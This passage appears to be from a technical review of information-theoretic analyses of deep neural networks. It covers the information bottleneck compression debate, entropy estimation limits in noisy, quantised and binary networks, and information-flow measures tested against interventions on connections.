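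The switch from drift to diffusion was real, but it occurred in ReLU and linear networks that did not compress. Saxe and colleagues reproduced it in a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output. At first the weights are too small for every example, so the gradients for all the examples point in the same direction. Near the minimum error, the gradients for individual examples still point in either direction, but they cancel out on average. The average gradient then becomes small compared with the variation, whether or not the network loses information. This also removes the support that the 2017 paper had drawn from MNIST.

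### Linear networks and generalisation

Saxe and colleagues tested the link between compression and generalisation in linear networks, whose neurons pass on their weighted sums unchanged. These networks can compute only linear functions, but they still learn through a complicated process and can overfit. Their mutual information and generalisation error can both be calculated with exact formulas.

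A "teacher" network with fixed random weights generated the data by adding noise to a weighted sum of 100 inputs. A "student" with 100 hidden neurons then learned to imitate it. The student's expected error on new data is

E = ‖W₀ − W‖² + σ²

where W₀ stands for the teacher's weights, W for the student's combined weights across all layers, and σ² for the variance of the noise, which no student can predict. The information in the hidden layer also follows from the weights, once one assumes a fixed amount of noise in that layer. The network itself had no such noise.

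One student generalised well and another overfitted substantially, but neither compressed. The second had exactly as many training examples as inputs, which is the worst case for overfitting in linear networks. Saxe and colleagues also trained the original tanh network on only 30% of the patterns, and it overfitted modestly but still compressed. Networks could therefore generalise well or overfit, with or without compression.

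| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network in the original setting | tanh network with 30% of the patterns |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; linear network | linear network with as many examples as inputs |

The lower left cell, generalisation without compression, is the strongest evidence against the original account, because Tishby and Zaslavsky had called compression necessary for generalisation. The upper right cell, compression without generalisation, is less surprising given the original result with 5% of the patterns.

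However, all 100 inputs in the linear test varied equally and were equally likely to matter, so there was nothing in particular to discard. Compression could hardly have helped, so its absence is weak evidence about tasks like reading digits, where much of the image is irrelevant.

Saxe and colleagues therefore ran a version with 30 relevant inputs and 70 that the teacher ignored. The hidden layer's information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, as the bottleneck theory would suggest. But it fell while the network was still learning from the relevant inputs, and the layer's total information about the input never fell. A network can thus discard irrelevant detail without a separate compression phase, and this can be invisible in the information plane, because the horizontal axis shows only the total.

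### Infinite or constant information

The more basic objection behind these tests is that there may have been nothing to measure. The networks in the 2017 experiment are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same activations. If the input is continuous, the true mutual information between it and a layer is generally infinite.

In the one-neuron example with w = 1, 30 intervals give 4.9 bits. Each halving of the interval width adds about one bit, without limit, because the exact output of tanh determines the input to unlimited decimal places. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* cites a proof that the information is infinite for many common activation functions, including tanh.

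With a finite list of inputs, the information a layer holds about the input is finite, but it usually stays constant during training. Two different patterns almost never produce exactly the same activations in a whole layer, so the activations are enough to identify the pattern. The layer therefore holds 12 bits about the input for the 4,096 patterns of the sphere task, and 13.3 bits for the 10,000 MNIST test images. It also holds all the input's information about the label. In a true information plane for the sphere task, practically every layer would stay at 12 bits about the input and 0.99 bits about the label from before training until the end, and the theoretical limit on errors would never improve.

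A ReLU layer can still merge two patterns if both leave all its neurons at zero, and any layer can merge patterns when the computer rounds its outputs. When Saxe and colleagues used the computer's full precision, roughly 2³² values per neuron instead of 30, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the narrowest layers lost information, near the end of training, when outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that rounding made them identical.

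A curve that moves in the plane therefore depends on the resolution the experimenter chose. It still measures how easily the activations can be told apart at that resolution, and Saxe and colleagues allow that such a measure might be useful. But it lacks two properties that had made mutual information attractive.

Estimates of information made by sorting activations into intervals can violate the data processing inequality, which says that a later layer cannot hold more information than an earlier one. This can happen because the estimates use the interval numbers, while the network passes exact activations from layer to layer. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* describes a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 neurons in which the fourth layer had a higher estimate than the third throughout training, because its 12 neurons had more possible combinations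 of intervals than the third layer's two.

Assuming noise also means that reversible recoding no longer leaves the measurement unchanged. In a linear network with one hidden neuron, multiplying the weight into that neuron by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, so it generalises identically. But with noise of variance 1 assumed at the hidden neuron, raising the incoming weight from 1 to 10 increases the measured information about a normally distributed input from 0.5 bits to 3.3.

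### The original authors' reply

The two sides argued on OpenReview, where ICLR reviews papers in public, before the paper appeared. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck* (2022). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with further estimators, including kernel density estimation, and still found no compression in their ReLU networks. Another group later applied its own new estimator to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's ReLU network and again saw both phases.

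Shwartz-Ziv makes a fuller case in his thesis. He argues that using a single range of intervals for all layers and all of training mixes unrelated things, because activations in a ReLU network vary enormously, and he makes the same objection to a fixed level of noise. He also cites groups that found compression with other estimators, in ReLU networks on MNIST and in a much larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Finally, he points out that researchers routinely add noise or intervals only for the measurement, to get a finite value where the information would otherwise be infinite.

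These arguments undermine the claim that ReLU networks never compress. Saxe and colleagues wrote in the 2018 version of their paper that ReLU "does not exhibit a compression phase", and in the 2019 version they added the qualifier "under standard training procedures". But a ReLU network that compresses does not show that compression is general, and this reply does not re-establish randomness as the cause. The criticism about poor estimation also does not apply to the linear networks. Their information is exact once the noise is fixed, so a better estimator could not change it, although the choice of noise is still arbitrary.

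Some networks are invertible by design, so one can reconstruct the input from any hidden layer, yet they still classify images very well. Shwartz-Ziv suggests in the thesis that these networks gradually separate relevant from irrelevant information and discard the irrelevant part only at the final step. That is plausible, but every digit classifier discards information at the final step, because its answer is only one of ten digits. If separating the information is enough in the hidden layers, then a fall in their information about the input is not what makes a network generalise.

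### Intervals that adapt to the activations

The complaint about fixed intervals led Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) to run an experiment, reported in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*. They found that the largest activations in a ReLU network could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and between stages of training. When one range covered all layers and stages, some layers at some stages had all their values in the lowest interval. They therefore set new boundaries for every layer at every stage, so that each interval contained the same number of distinct activation values. As a second method, they used kernel density estimation with noise scaled to the layer's largest activation.

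For the single neuron above, such intervals would remove the effect of the weight. Thirty equally filled intervals give 4.9 bits for tanh at any w, until the computer's rounding affects the result, and the ReLU figure would also be constant. If a layer still compresses under this measurement, the cause can't be growing weights that push its outputs into fixed end intervals. Its neurons must be responding more alike, or responding to fewer distinctions between patterns.

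Chelombiev and colleagues used the 12-bit task and hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, with 50 random starts for each activation function. One ReLU network that showed almost no compression with fixed intervals showed clear compression with adaptive ones. With other starts, some ReLU networks compressed first and fitted afterwards, some only fitted, and some had hidden layers that barely moved. Averaged over all 50 starts, the rises and falls mostly cancelled out. Tanh compressed most, but three functions without an upper limit (ELU, Swish and a shifted version of softplus) also compressed on average.

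Saturation is therefore one cause of measured compression but not the only one, which corrects the simplest reading of Saxe and colleagues. This does less to support the original theory, which predicted fitting followed by compression. Here the order, and whether compression happened at all, depended on the random starting weights.

The same networks gave little support to the claimed link between compression and generalisation. Chelombiev and colleagues scored each network's compression by how far the information in its layers had fallen from its peak. The score had no significant correlation with accuracy in the hidden layers, but in the output layer more compression went with higher accuracy. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* points out that the output-layer result is expected because a confident network gives outputs close to 0 or 1, which fall into few combinations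 of intervals.

The results were more favourable to the theory when Chelombiev and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, a standard way to reduce overfitting. The ReLU networks then compressed strongly late in training while their test accuracy kept rising. However, the penalty could have caused both, and the experiment doesn't separate compression from the penalty's other effects.

The boundaries of adaptive intervals move at every stage of training, so a change in the measured information may come from the activations or from the new boundaries. The review calls these results particularly difficult to interpret. The basic objection also still applies, because the network doesn't use the intervals and the true information is infinite or constant.

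More experiments of this kind could not settle the dispute. Among the studies Lorenzen and colleagues list, six observed compression, six did not and nine had mixed results. But many of them used different estimators, and *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* argues that their charts are not comparable even though the axes have the same labels. Two such studies can therefore disagree without either being wrong. The true information is finite and able to change only if the network itself is noisy or coarse while it runs, and several groups later built such networks.

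## Networks built so that their information can be computed, 2019–2026

Adding a little random noise to every neuron's output, or allowing each neuron only a few possible outputs, makes the information in a network's layers finite and able to change during training. The next layer receives the noisy or rounded values, so the rest of the network can't use the detail that the noise or rounding removes.

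Noise limits information because it makes nearby outputs hard to tell apart. With added noise of standard deviation β, a tanh neuron can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + 1/β²)

bits. This is 7.6 bits for β = 0.005, and it becomes infinite only when β is zero. The weights determine how far apart the outputs for different inputs lie, so training can raise or lower the information.

When each neuron's value is rounded to one of v possible values, a layer of n neurons has vⁿ possible states and carries at most n log₂ v bits, so ten binary neurons carry at most 10 bits. The information falls when inputs that used to produce different states start to round to the same one.

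### Noise in every neuron

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added independent, normally distributed noise to every hidden neuron during both training and measurement. They first checked whether the noise hurt performance. A digit classifier misread about 50 of 10,000 images without noise and about the same number when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1, but about 2,200 when it was 0.5.

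Their simplest example is a single tanh neuron with four possible inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 have one label, and 3 has the other. Training keeps increasing the weight w and sets the bias to about −2.3w, which puts the steep part of the curve between 1 and 3. The table shows the results for β = 0.01 with equally likely inputs.

| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Distinguishable groups | Information about the input |
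|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 0.3 | −0.92, −0.76, −0.37, 0.21 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.86, 0.60 | 3 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.97 | 2 | 0.81 bits |

The information rises while the four outputs separate, then falls in two steps as the three inputs with the same label merge. The merging does not harm classification, because the label has an entropy of only 0.81 bits. If the noise is much stronger, the outputs for those three inputs are never distinguishable, and the information only rises. The noise level can therefore still determine whether compression appears, although the network itself must now operate with that noise.

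Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the 12-bit tanh network of 2017 with β = 0.005. It classified 97% of the test patterns correctly, and the information in its deeper layers rose and fell. The fifth layer has three neurons, so one can plot its states as points in a cube. Early in training the points spread out along a curve and the information increased. Around epoch 80, points of the same class began to cluster and the information dropped. It dropped further as the neurons saturated and pushed the clusters into opposite corners.

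Compression like that reported in 2017 therefore does occur in a noisy network. Sorting the activations into intervals also gave curves that rose and fell with the clustering, in both noisy and noiseless networks. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier plots had tracked clustering, even though the true information in those networks could not change.

Clustering came from narrowing layers as well as from saturation. A linear version of the network, which can't saturate, still formed clusters and lost information as its layers squeezed the data into fewer dimensions. Saxe and colleagues had seen no compression in linear networks, but theirs had as many hidden neurons as inputs. ReLU networks showed almost no compression here either. Some of their states gathered at zero while others spread out without limit, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

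The comparison with generalisation again went against the original theory. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a second tanh network with a penalty that pushed each layer's weights towards an orthonormal matrix, which keeps the weights from growing and saturating the neurons. Apart from small early fluctuations, this network did not compress, yet it reached 98% accuracy. From about epoch 3,200, the network without the penalty kept compressing while its error on the test patterns grew. The network with the penalty therefore generalised better without compression, but the penalty itself may improve generalisation, so the comparison does not show that compression is harmful.

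These figures are still estimates. Adding noise makes the true information finite, but computing it requires many simulated runs, and the number needed grows exponentially with the layer's width. For the 12-bit network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that adding more did not change the result.

### When clustering and information part ways

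Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, proved one direction of the link. They considered the surplus information in a layer, meaning what it holds about the input beyond what it holds about the label. If V is the average squared distance of the layer's states from the centre of their class, after scaling so that the longest state has length 1, then

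surplus information ≤ V / (2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of a small noise added for the analysis, on the same scale. The result is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give, and 1 nat is 1.44 bits. Tight clusters therefore guarantee little surplus information. With σ = 0.01, however, V has to fall to 0.0002 before the formula guarantees less than 1 nat, so moderate clustering guarantees very little.

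Their analysis may also explain why compression comes late. The clusters can keep tightening long after the network has fitted its training data, depending on the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Unlike the 2017 account, this explanation does not rely on random differences between batches.

The reverse does not hold, because a layer can also lose information by becoming noisier. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) compared about 500 trained networks of eight designs. In one group, the networks learned how much noise to add for each input. Networks in this group with tighter clusters tended to hold more information about the input. The rank correlation between cluster tightness and information was 0.75 on the training data, on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares only the order of the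 values. In a second group, with a fixed amount of noise, the tendency was weaker and in some settings reversed.

This is consistent with what Goldfeld and colleagues saw. They followed single networks through training with the noise held constant, so a fall in information had to come from the positions of the states. Adilova and colleagues compared finished networks, and in the first group the noise differed between networks. A network under strong pressure to classify well learned to use less noise and form tighter clusters, which raised both quantities.

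The second group got its noise from dropout. Ordinary dropout, which switches neurons fully on or off, doesn't make the information finite. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) proved this in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, using the fact that all the neurons are sometimes on together, and the layer then passes on its exact activations. Multiplying each output by a continuously varying random number does make the information finite. In a digit network with this kind of dropout, their estimate showed clear compression, but sorting the same activations into intervals showed none. They could not tell whether sorting into intervals had missed something other than clustering or whether there were too few images for an accurate count.

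### Networks with 256 values per neuron

Lorenzen and colleagues wanted to settle the dispute between the 2017 paper and Saxe and colleagues while changing the original networks as little as possible. They used quantised networks, whose activations take only a few discrete values. After each layer, the program rounds every activation to one of 256 evenly spaced values between the layer's lowest and highest activations, and passes the rounded value on. Back-propagation ignores the rounding, because the rounding function has zero slope between its jumps and would block the error signal. Other researchers later used quantised networks to study redundancy.

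On the 12-bit task, they ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and counted the states, as in 2017, but these were the states the network itself used, so the result involves no estimation. They trained 50 networks with each activation function on the 12-bit task and 20 on MNIST.

| Task | Activation in hidden layers | Hidden layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-bit sphere task | tanh | Compression in the last one; the others stayed close to the maximum | Fitting, then compression |
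| 12-bit sphere task | ReLU | Fitting, but no compression phase | Fitting, then compression |
| MNIST, layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 | ReLU | Fitting in the last three; slight compression around epoch 1,500 | Fitting, then compression |

Some of the compression measured in the tanh network was real, but it occurred in only one hidden layer, whereas the original plots had shown it throughout the network. Saxe and colleagues were right that the ReLU version does not compress. Compression in the output layer is less informative because any confident classifier is expected to show it.

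When each neuron could take 16 values instead of 256, more layers lost information and the plots looked much like those of 2017, but the networks also fitted the data less well. The original measurement, which sorted activations into 30 intervals, therefore probably discarded detail that an ordinary network uses. With 32 bits per neuron, almost no information was lost between layers.

The measurement was informative for the MNIST network only because the network had a two-neuron layer. Two neurons with 256 values each have 65,536 possible states, slightly fewer than the number of images. This bottleneck limited accuracy to about 90%. Networks without this bottleneck, such as one with four layers of ten neurons, reached about 95% or more, but nearly every image then had its own state in every hidden layer, and the curves barely changed.

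### How many images a count requires

Goldfeld and colleagues had reached the same limit in a noiseless digit-recognition network with two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, followed by two fully connected layers. They sorted each neuron's activation into only two intervals, negative and positive, but the entropy stayed close to ln(10,000) = 9.210 nats, or 13.3 bits, in every hidden layer throughout training. That is the maximum for 10,000 images, so practically every image had its own pattern of signs.

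The whole-layer entropy could not vary, so it did not reflect how the network changed during training. The entropy of single neurons in the third layer mostly fell over the 128 epochs. After one epoch, the two fully connected layers already placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, while the convolutional layers did little to separate the digits.

The ceiling comes from estimating entropy by counting, which uses the share of images that produce a pattern as that pattern's probability. If all N images produce different patterns, each pattern gets a probability of 1/N, and the estimate is log₂ N whatever the true entropy is. A layer of 20 binary neurons might have a true entropy of 20 bits at the start of training and 15 at the end. With 10,000 images, the estimate would be close to 13.3 bits both times.

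Well before the ceiling, the estimate is already too low, because a sample misses many of the rarer patterns. Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, worked out how errors of this kind depend on the number of images N and the number of possible patterns k. Maximilian Nothnagel and Bernhard Geiger apply their result to binary networks in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. Roughly, a reliable count requires

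N ≈ (k / log₂ k)²

For D binary neurons k is 2ᴰ, so each extra neuron nearly quadruples the number of images.

| Binary neurons in the layer | Possible patterns | Images required, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 330 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,500 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 35,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.7 billion |

The 10,000 test images of MNIST are therefore enough for about ten binary neurons. This is a rule of thumb, because the theory gives the rate of growth but no exact constant. Nothnagel and Geiger tested the rule on artificial data with a known entropy, using 1,000 samples of up to 20 independent random bits. The estimate began to fall below the true entropy at seven or eight bits and then levelled off at log₂ 1,000, just under 10 bits, which is about half the true entropy of 20 fair bits.

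This casts doubt on earlier results from networks with discrete activations. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020) studied networks whose weights and activations were all −1 or 1. They saw no separate compression phase on the 12-bit task. On MNIST, the information in the hidden layers fell from the start of training, and the variation between batches shrank, whereas the 2017 explanation requires it to become dominant. But their MNIST layers had at least 20 neurons, far too many to estimate the information from 60,000 images. Nothnagel and Geiger object to the MNIST results of Lorenzen and colleagues for the same reason. Eight neurons with 256 possible values each have about 10¹⁹ joint states and would require about 10³⁵ images.

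Part of these results is still usable, because counting tends to underestimate entropy, most severely when the true value is high. A drop from the ceiling to a few bits is therefore probably real, though its size is unknown. When the estimate stays at the ceiling, however, the true value could be changing in almost any way. The objection doesn't apply to Lorenzen and colleagues, who counted every possible input, so the 12 bits they found in some layers are the true value.

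### 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger then restricted their measurements almost entirely to layers narrow enough for their states to be counted. Their networks have binary activations in the fully connected hidden layers but ordinary weights. They ran each of 125 experiments three times, training 375 networks for 3,000 epochs each. The experiments covered the 12-bit sphere task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They also varied the network's layout and the strength of weight decay.

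They summarised each layer's compression in one number:

ϱ = (I_max − I_end) / I_max

I_max is the most information about the input that the layer held in any epoch, and I_end is the average amount it held over the last 50 epochs. A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6 has a compression factor of 25%. In the weight-decay experiments, some compression appeared on all four datasets, and a large majority of the experiments had a compression factor of at least 25%.

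The factor is positive for any layer that ends below its peak, even one whose information is rising again at the end, so it does not show when the information fell. In the three examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plot in detail, the peak came in the first epoch, so the layers had no earlier phase of gaining information about the input. They suggest that the starting weights cause this. Small random weights keep the estimate for a tanh neuron low, but they give a binary neuron a random mixture of both values, which makes its estimate high. The rise at the start of the 2017 curves may therefore be partly due to small starting weights.

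The three examples also compress in different ways. In a network trained on MNIST, most of the fall in information about the input happened within the first hundred epochs. The last hidden layer ended slightly above log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so it had nearly reduced the images to ten patterns, one per digit, and the network was 96.8% accurate. On FashionMNIST, the last hidden layer lost information and then regained it until it held almost as much as the layer before. Such a layer only recodes what it receives, so the network could probably do without it. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy was only 53.3%, information about the input fell faster than information about the label rose.

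To test whether compression is linked to generalisation, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the rank correlation between a layer's final information about the input and the network's accuracy on data outside the training set. If compression helps, networks with less information about the input should be more accurate, so the correlation should be negative. The table gives the values for the last hidden layer.

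| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide first layer, then 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons | −0.76 | −0.36 | not tested |
| LeNet5, a standard convolutional network | −0.57 | −0.29 (not significant) | −0.64 |
| Small network of 50, 10 and 10 neurons | 0.38 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.86 | not tested |
| Hourglass, which widens again after the bottleneck | 0.78 | 0.60 | not tested |

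On the 12-bit task, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.60 in all four hidden layers, so the compressed networks did worse. Two of those layers were too wide for the roughly 800 patterns used in the count. Counting all 4,096 would have avoided the problem.

In the table, the sign depends more on the type of network than on the images. In the bottleneck and hourglass networks, this is because the narrowest layer has only 2 to 10 neurons. A layer of two binary neurons has only four states, so later layers can distinguish at most four groups of images, and the network must misread at least six of the ten digits. Low information and low accuracy therefore go together by construction in these networks, which is little evidence of whether discarding irrelevant detail helps.

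The other positive correlations are harder to dismiss. In the small network on FashionMNIST, increasing the weight decay first raised both accuracy and information, then lowered both. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a layer can have low information because it has discarded irrelevant detail or because it has learned too little, and the measurement does not distinguish between the two. They could not explain why stronger weight decay increased the information in a layer on MNIST while accuracy fell.

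### Information over the steps of a sequence

All these curves show how a layer changes over training. In *Compression Through Time*, Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026) instead measured change over the course of an input sequence, in recurrent networks that had finished training. These networks read an input one element at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next, using the same weights at every step. The horizontal axis of the paper's plots is the position in the sequence, so a rise and fall there shows how the network handles a single input and is not evidence for or against two phases of training.

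The networks were LSTMs, a common recurrent design, with ten neurons per layer and binary outputs. One task used MNIST digits, each redrawn as 38 pen movements. As the network processed the drawing, the information in its outputs rose, then fell over the last few steps. The rise is consistent with the data processing inequality because each step adds new input. The fall does not mean the network has lost the information, because the LSTM also has a second, continuous memory that the measurement leaves out.

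Kopp and colleagues attribute the fall to the final step, the only one at which the classifier reads the outputs. Training favours a few well-separated output patterns at that step, ideally one for each class. Because the same weights operate at every step, the network starts merging patterns early whenever an earlier step resembles the final one. Merging them too early loses information about what the network has read, which it still needs.

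The test gave the network an extra input that signals the end of the sequence. The network had to tell which of two random processes had produced a series of 150 numbers. Each condition had five networks.

| End signal | Information at step 140 | Information at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Last step only | 5.2 bits | 3.4 bits |
| Last 10 steps | 5.3 bits | 2.5 bits |

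Without the signal, the outputs were already compressed ten steps before the end. With it, the network kept more information until the signal came and then compressed sharply, as the explanation predicts. In a second test, the series alternated between informative stretches and pure noise. Networks trained on series that always ended with an informative stretch compressed during the informative stretches, and those trained on series that ended in noise did the opposite. The result was less clear when the uninformative stretches kept most of the structure of the series and lacked only the part that distinguished the two processes.

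Compression did not improve accuracy in these networks either. Across four datasets, one- and two-layer networks with more information in their outputs, averaged over all steps, tended to be more accurate. Five of the eight correlations were significant, none was negative, and the largest was 0.45. Kopp and colleagues suggest that their networks were too small for the tasks, and that compression might still help a network with more capacity than it needs.

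## Tracing paths through a network and testing them by intervention, 2019–2022

The information plane describes a whole layer with two numbers, which don't show the route information takes through it. Finding the route requires measuring the information in single neurons or connections and checking that the network uses it.

### When a connection carries information

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, proposed a definition of information flow for any network whose nodes send each other signals in discrete steps. They were mainly thinking of the brain, but a layered artificial network also fits. The experimenter chooses a variable to follow, such as the correct digit, and calls it the message M. The definition had to ensure that if no connection carries information about M at one step, none carries it at a later step.

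The simplest candidate definition, under which a connection carries information about M if its signal X satisfies I(M;X) > 0, fails in the following example. Node A holds M, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Node C flips a coin, Z, and sends the result to both A and node B. A then sends B the exclusive-or M ⊕ Z, which is 1 if M and Z differ and 0 if they are the same.

| M | Z | Signal from A (M ⊕ Z) | Signal from C (Z) | Exclusive-or of the two signals |
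|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of M, so neither signal alone gives any information about M. But B recovers M perfectly by combining them. Under the simple definition, the message starts at A, is absent from every connection in the middle, and reappears at B.

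One repair is to also count a connection if its signal gives information about M once one other signal is known. This works here because I(M; M ⊕ Z | Z) is 1 bit. It fails if A uses two coin flips and sends M ⊕ Z₁ ⊕ Z₂, with Z₁ and Z₂ sent separately, because B then needs all three signals to recover M. Conditioning on all the other signals solves that case but fails when signals are duplicated. If M ⊕ Z and Z each travel on two connections, the other signals always include a copy of the one being tested, so it adds no information about M.

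Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover therefore let the set of other signals vary. A connection E carries information about M if there is at least one set S of other connections at the same step, possibly empty, for which

I(M; X(E) | X(S)) > 0

With the spare copies, S can contain one copy of Z and leave out the second copy of M ⊕ Z.

They proved that, under this definition, if the signals leaving a node depend on M, then at least one path from the input to that node carries information about M on every connection. If there were no such path, one could divide the nodes into two groups, with the input in the first and the node in the second, so that no connection from the first group to the second carries information about M. The earliest nodes in the second group receive signals only from the first. Those signals are independent of M even when combined, because the definition covers every combination.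 The signals these earliest nodes send are therefore also independent of M, and the same reasoning applies at each later step until it reaches the original node. The signals leaving that node would then be independent of M, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Under this definition, the connection from C to B in the example carries information about M, even though C's coin is independent of M. No definition based only on observing the signals at that step could include A but exclude C, because M ⊕ Z and Z have the same statistical relationship to M. Information flow is also not conserved, because nodes can copy or discard information. The connections on an information-carrying path are therefore candidates to test, and only an intervention can show what each one does.

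### Comparing flows with the effect of cutting connections

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested whether the connections with the largest flows are also the ones that affect the output most. This required an amount, whereas the original definition gives only a yes or no. All the connections leaving a neuron carry the same activation, multiplied by different weights, so they first defined the flow at a neuron V:

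F(V) = max I(M; X(V) | X(S))

where the maximum is over all sets S of other neurons in the layer. The flow on a connection is F(V) times the absolute value of its weight, a rule they describe as heuristic.

In the 1986 symmetry detector, hidden unit A on its own provides 0.11 bits of information about the answer. It provides 0.43 bits once unit B is known, so its flow is 0.43 bits. Unit B has the same flow, which brings the sum to 0.86 bits. The whole layer carries only 0.54 bits, so the flows are not shares of a total.

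A large flow does not guarantee a large effect. A neuron may carry a lot of information about a variable M but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it changes nothing. Conversely, a neuron that carries no information about M may act as a gate. Suppose a ReLU neuron adds M, which is 0 or 1, to a signal W. When W is 0, the neuron outputs M, and when W is below −1, it outputs 0. Removing W therefore changes how much of M gets through, even though W is independent of M.

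The experiments followed both the correct label and a protected attribute, such as sex, that should not influence the network's answer. Bias at the output is how accurately one can guess the protected attribute from that answer.

| Data | Label | Protected attribute | Neurons in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 synthetic examples | yes or no | yes or no | 3, 3, 2 |
| 10,600 people from the 1994 US census | income above or below $50,000 | sex | 3, 3, 2 and 5, 3, 3, 2 |
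| MNIST, four digits only | 4 or 9 versus 5 or 8 | odd or even | 784, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 2 |

Two of the three synthetic inputs gave information about the label for only one of the two groups. In the census and MNIST data, Venkatesh and colleagues skewed the examples two to one so that the networks would learn a bias. For each setting, they trained 100 networks from different random starts on half the data and measured flows on the other half.

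The information estimates came from a separate classifier trained to guess the label or the attribute from the activations. If the classifier guesses a balanced yes-or-no variable with accuracy a, the activations contain at least 1 − H(a) bits about that variable, where H(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. An accuracy of 90% implies at least 0.53 bits. The conditional information in the flow is estimated as the difference between two such estimates, so the result is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. The MNIST experiments used a faster estimate based on correlations.

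They then removed each connection on its own and recorded the change in accuracy and bias. The correlation between flow and change is negative if removing connections with larger flows produces larger falls in accuracy or bias. The table lists the correlations from the earliest measured layer of connections to the last.

| Network | Label flow and change in accuracy | Attribute flow and change in bias |
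|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census, smaller | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census, larger | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| MNIST | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, 0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, 0.03, 0.12 |

At best, the flow accounts for 59% of the variation in the effect (0.77 squared). On MNIST it always accounts for less than 4%, and for bias in the last layer the correlation has the wrong sign. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing one connection from the larger MNIST network rarely matters, so there was little effect to predict. They attribute the weak results in the last layer of the other networks to redundancy, because the two output neurons encode the same yes-or-no answer and cutting one connection affects only one of them.

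The correlations have another possible explanation. A connection's weight is part of its measured flow, and cutting a strong connection may change the output more than cutting a weak one, whatever information it carries. Venkatesh and colleagues largely avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they ranked neurons by the ratio of attribute flow to label flow, which doesn't involve the outgoing weights. They gradually weakened all the outgoing connections of the highest-ranked neurons, then did the same with single connections and with whole paths. On the synthetic data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy fell by about 2. Reversing the ranking made bias rise. In the smaller census network, choosing at random gave results between those of the two rankings. On the census data, weakening neurons also worked better than weakening single connections. The flows therefore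 help to choose which parts of a network to weaken, at least in networks with a handful of neurons, even though they predict the effect of a single cut poorly.

The size of a neuron's incoming weights can be a worse guide to its importance than a measure based on information. *Shannon observables* (2025) reports correlations between several measures of a neuron's importance and the accuracy lost when it is knocked out, in MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of five neurons. Weight size had correlations of 0.36, −0.25 and 0.27 in the three layers, and only the first was significant. Only one measure, which was based on information, had a significant correlation in every layer.

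### Driving a layer with random activity

Two neurons can share information because one influences the other or because both respond to the same pixels. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, removed the second possibility by replacing a layer's normal activity with noise. They set every neuron in the layer to a random value, independently of the others, and measured how much information about these values reached the next layer:

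EI = I(L₁; L₂) | do(L₁ = Hmax)

EI is effective information, and L₁ and L₂ are the two layers. "Do" means that the experimenter sets the values instead of observing them, and Hmax means all values are equally likely. The measure comes from neuroscience. *An information integration theory of consciousness* explains that any information the target shares with an independent noise source must be due to the source's effect on the target.

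For a single connection, effective information first rises with the weight and then falls. In neurons with S-shaped activation functions, it falls because the neurons saturate. Effective information peaks at a weight of about 2.72 for the logistic function, 1.31 for tanh and 1 for ReLU. The largest weights in a network are therefore not necessarily the most influential.

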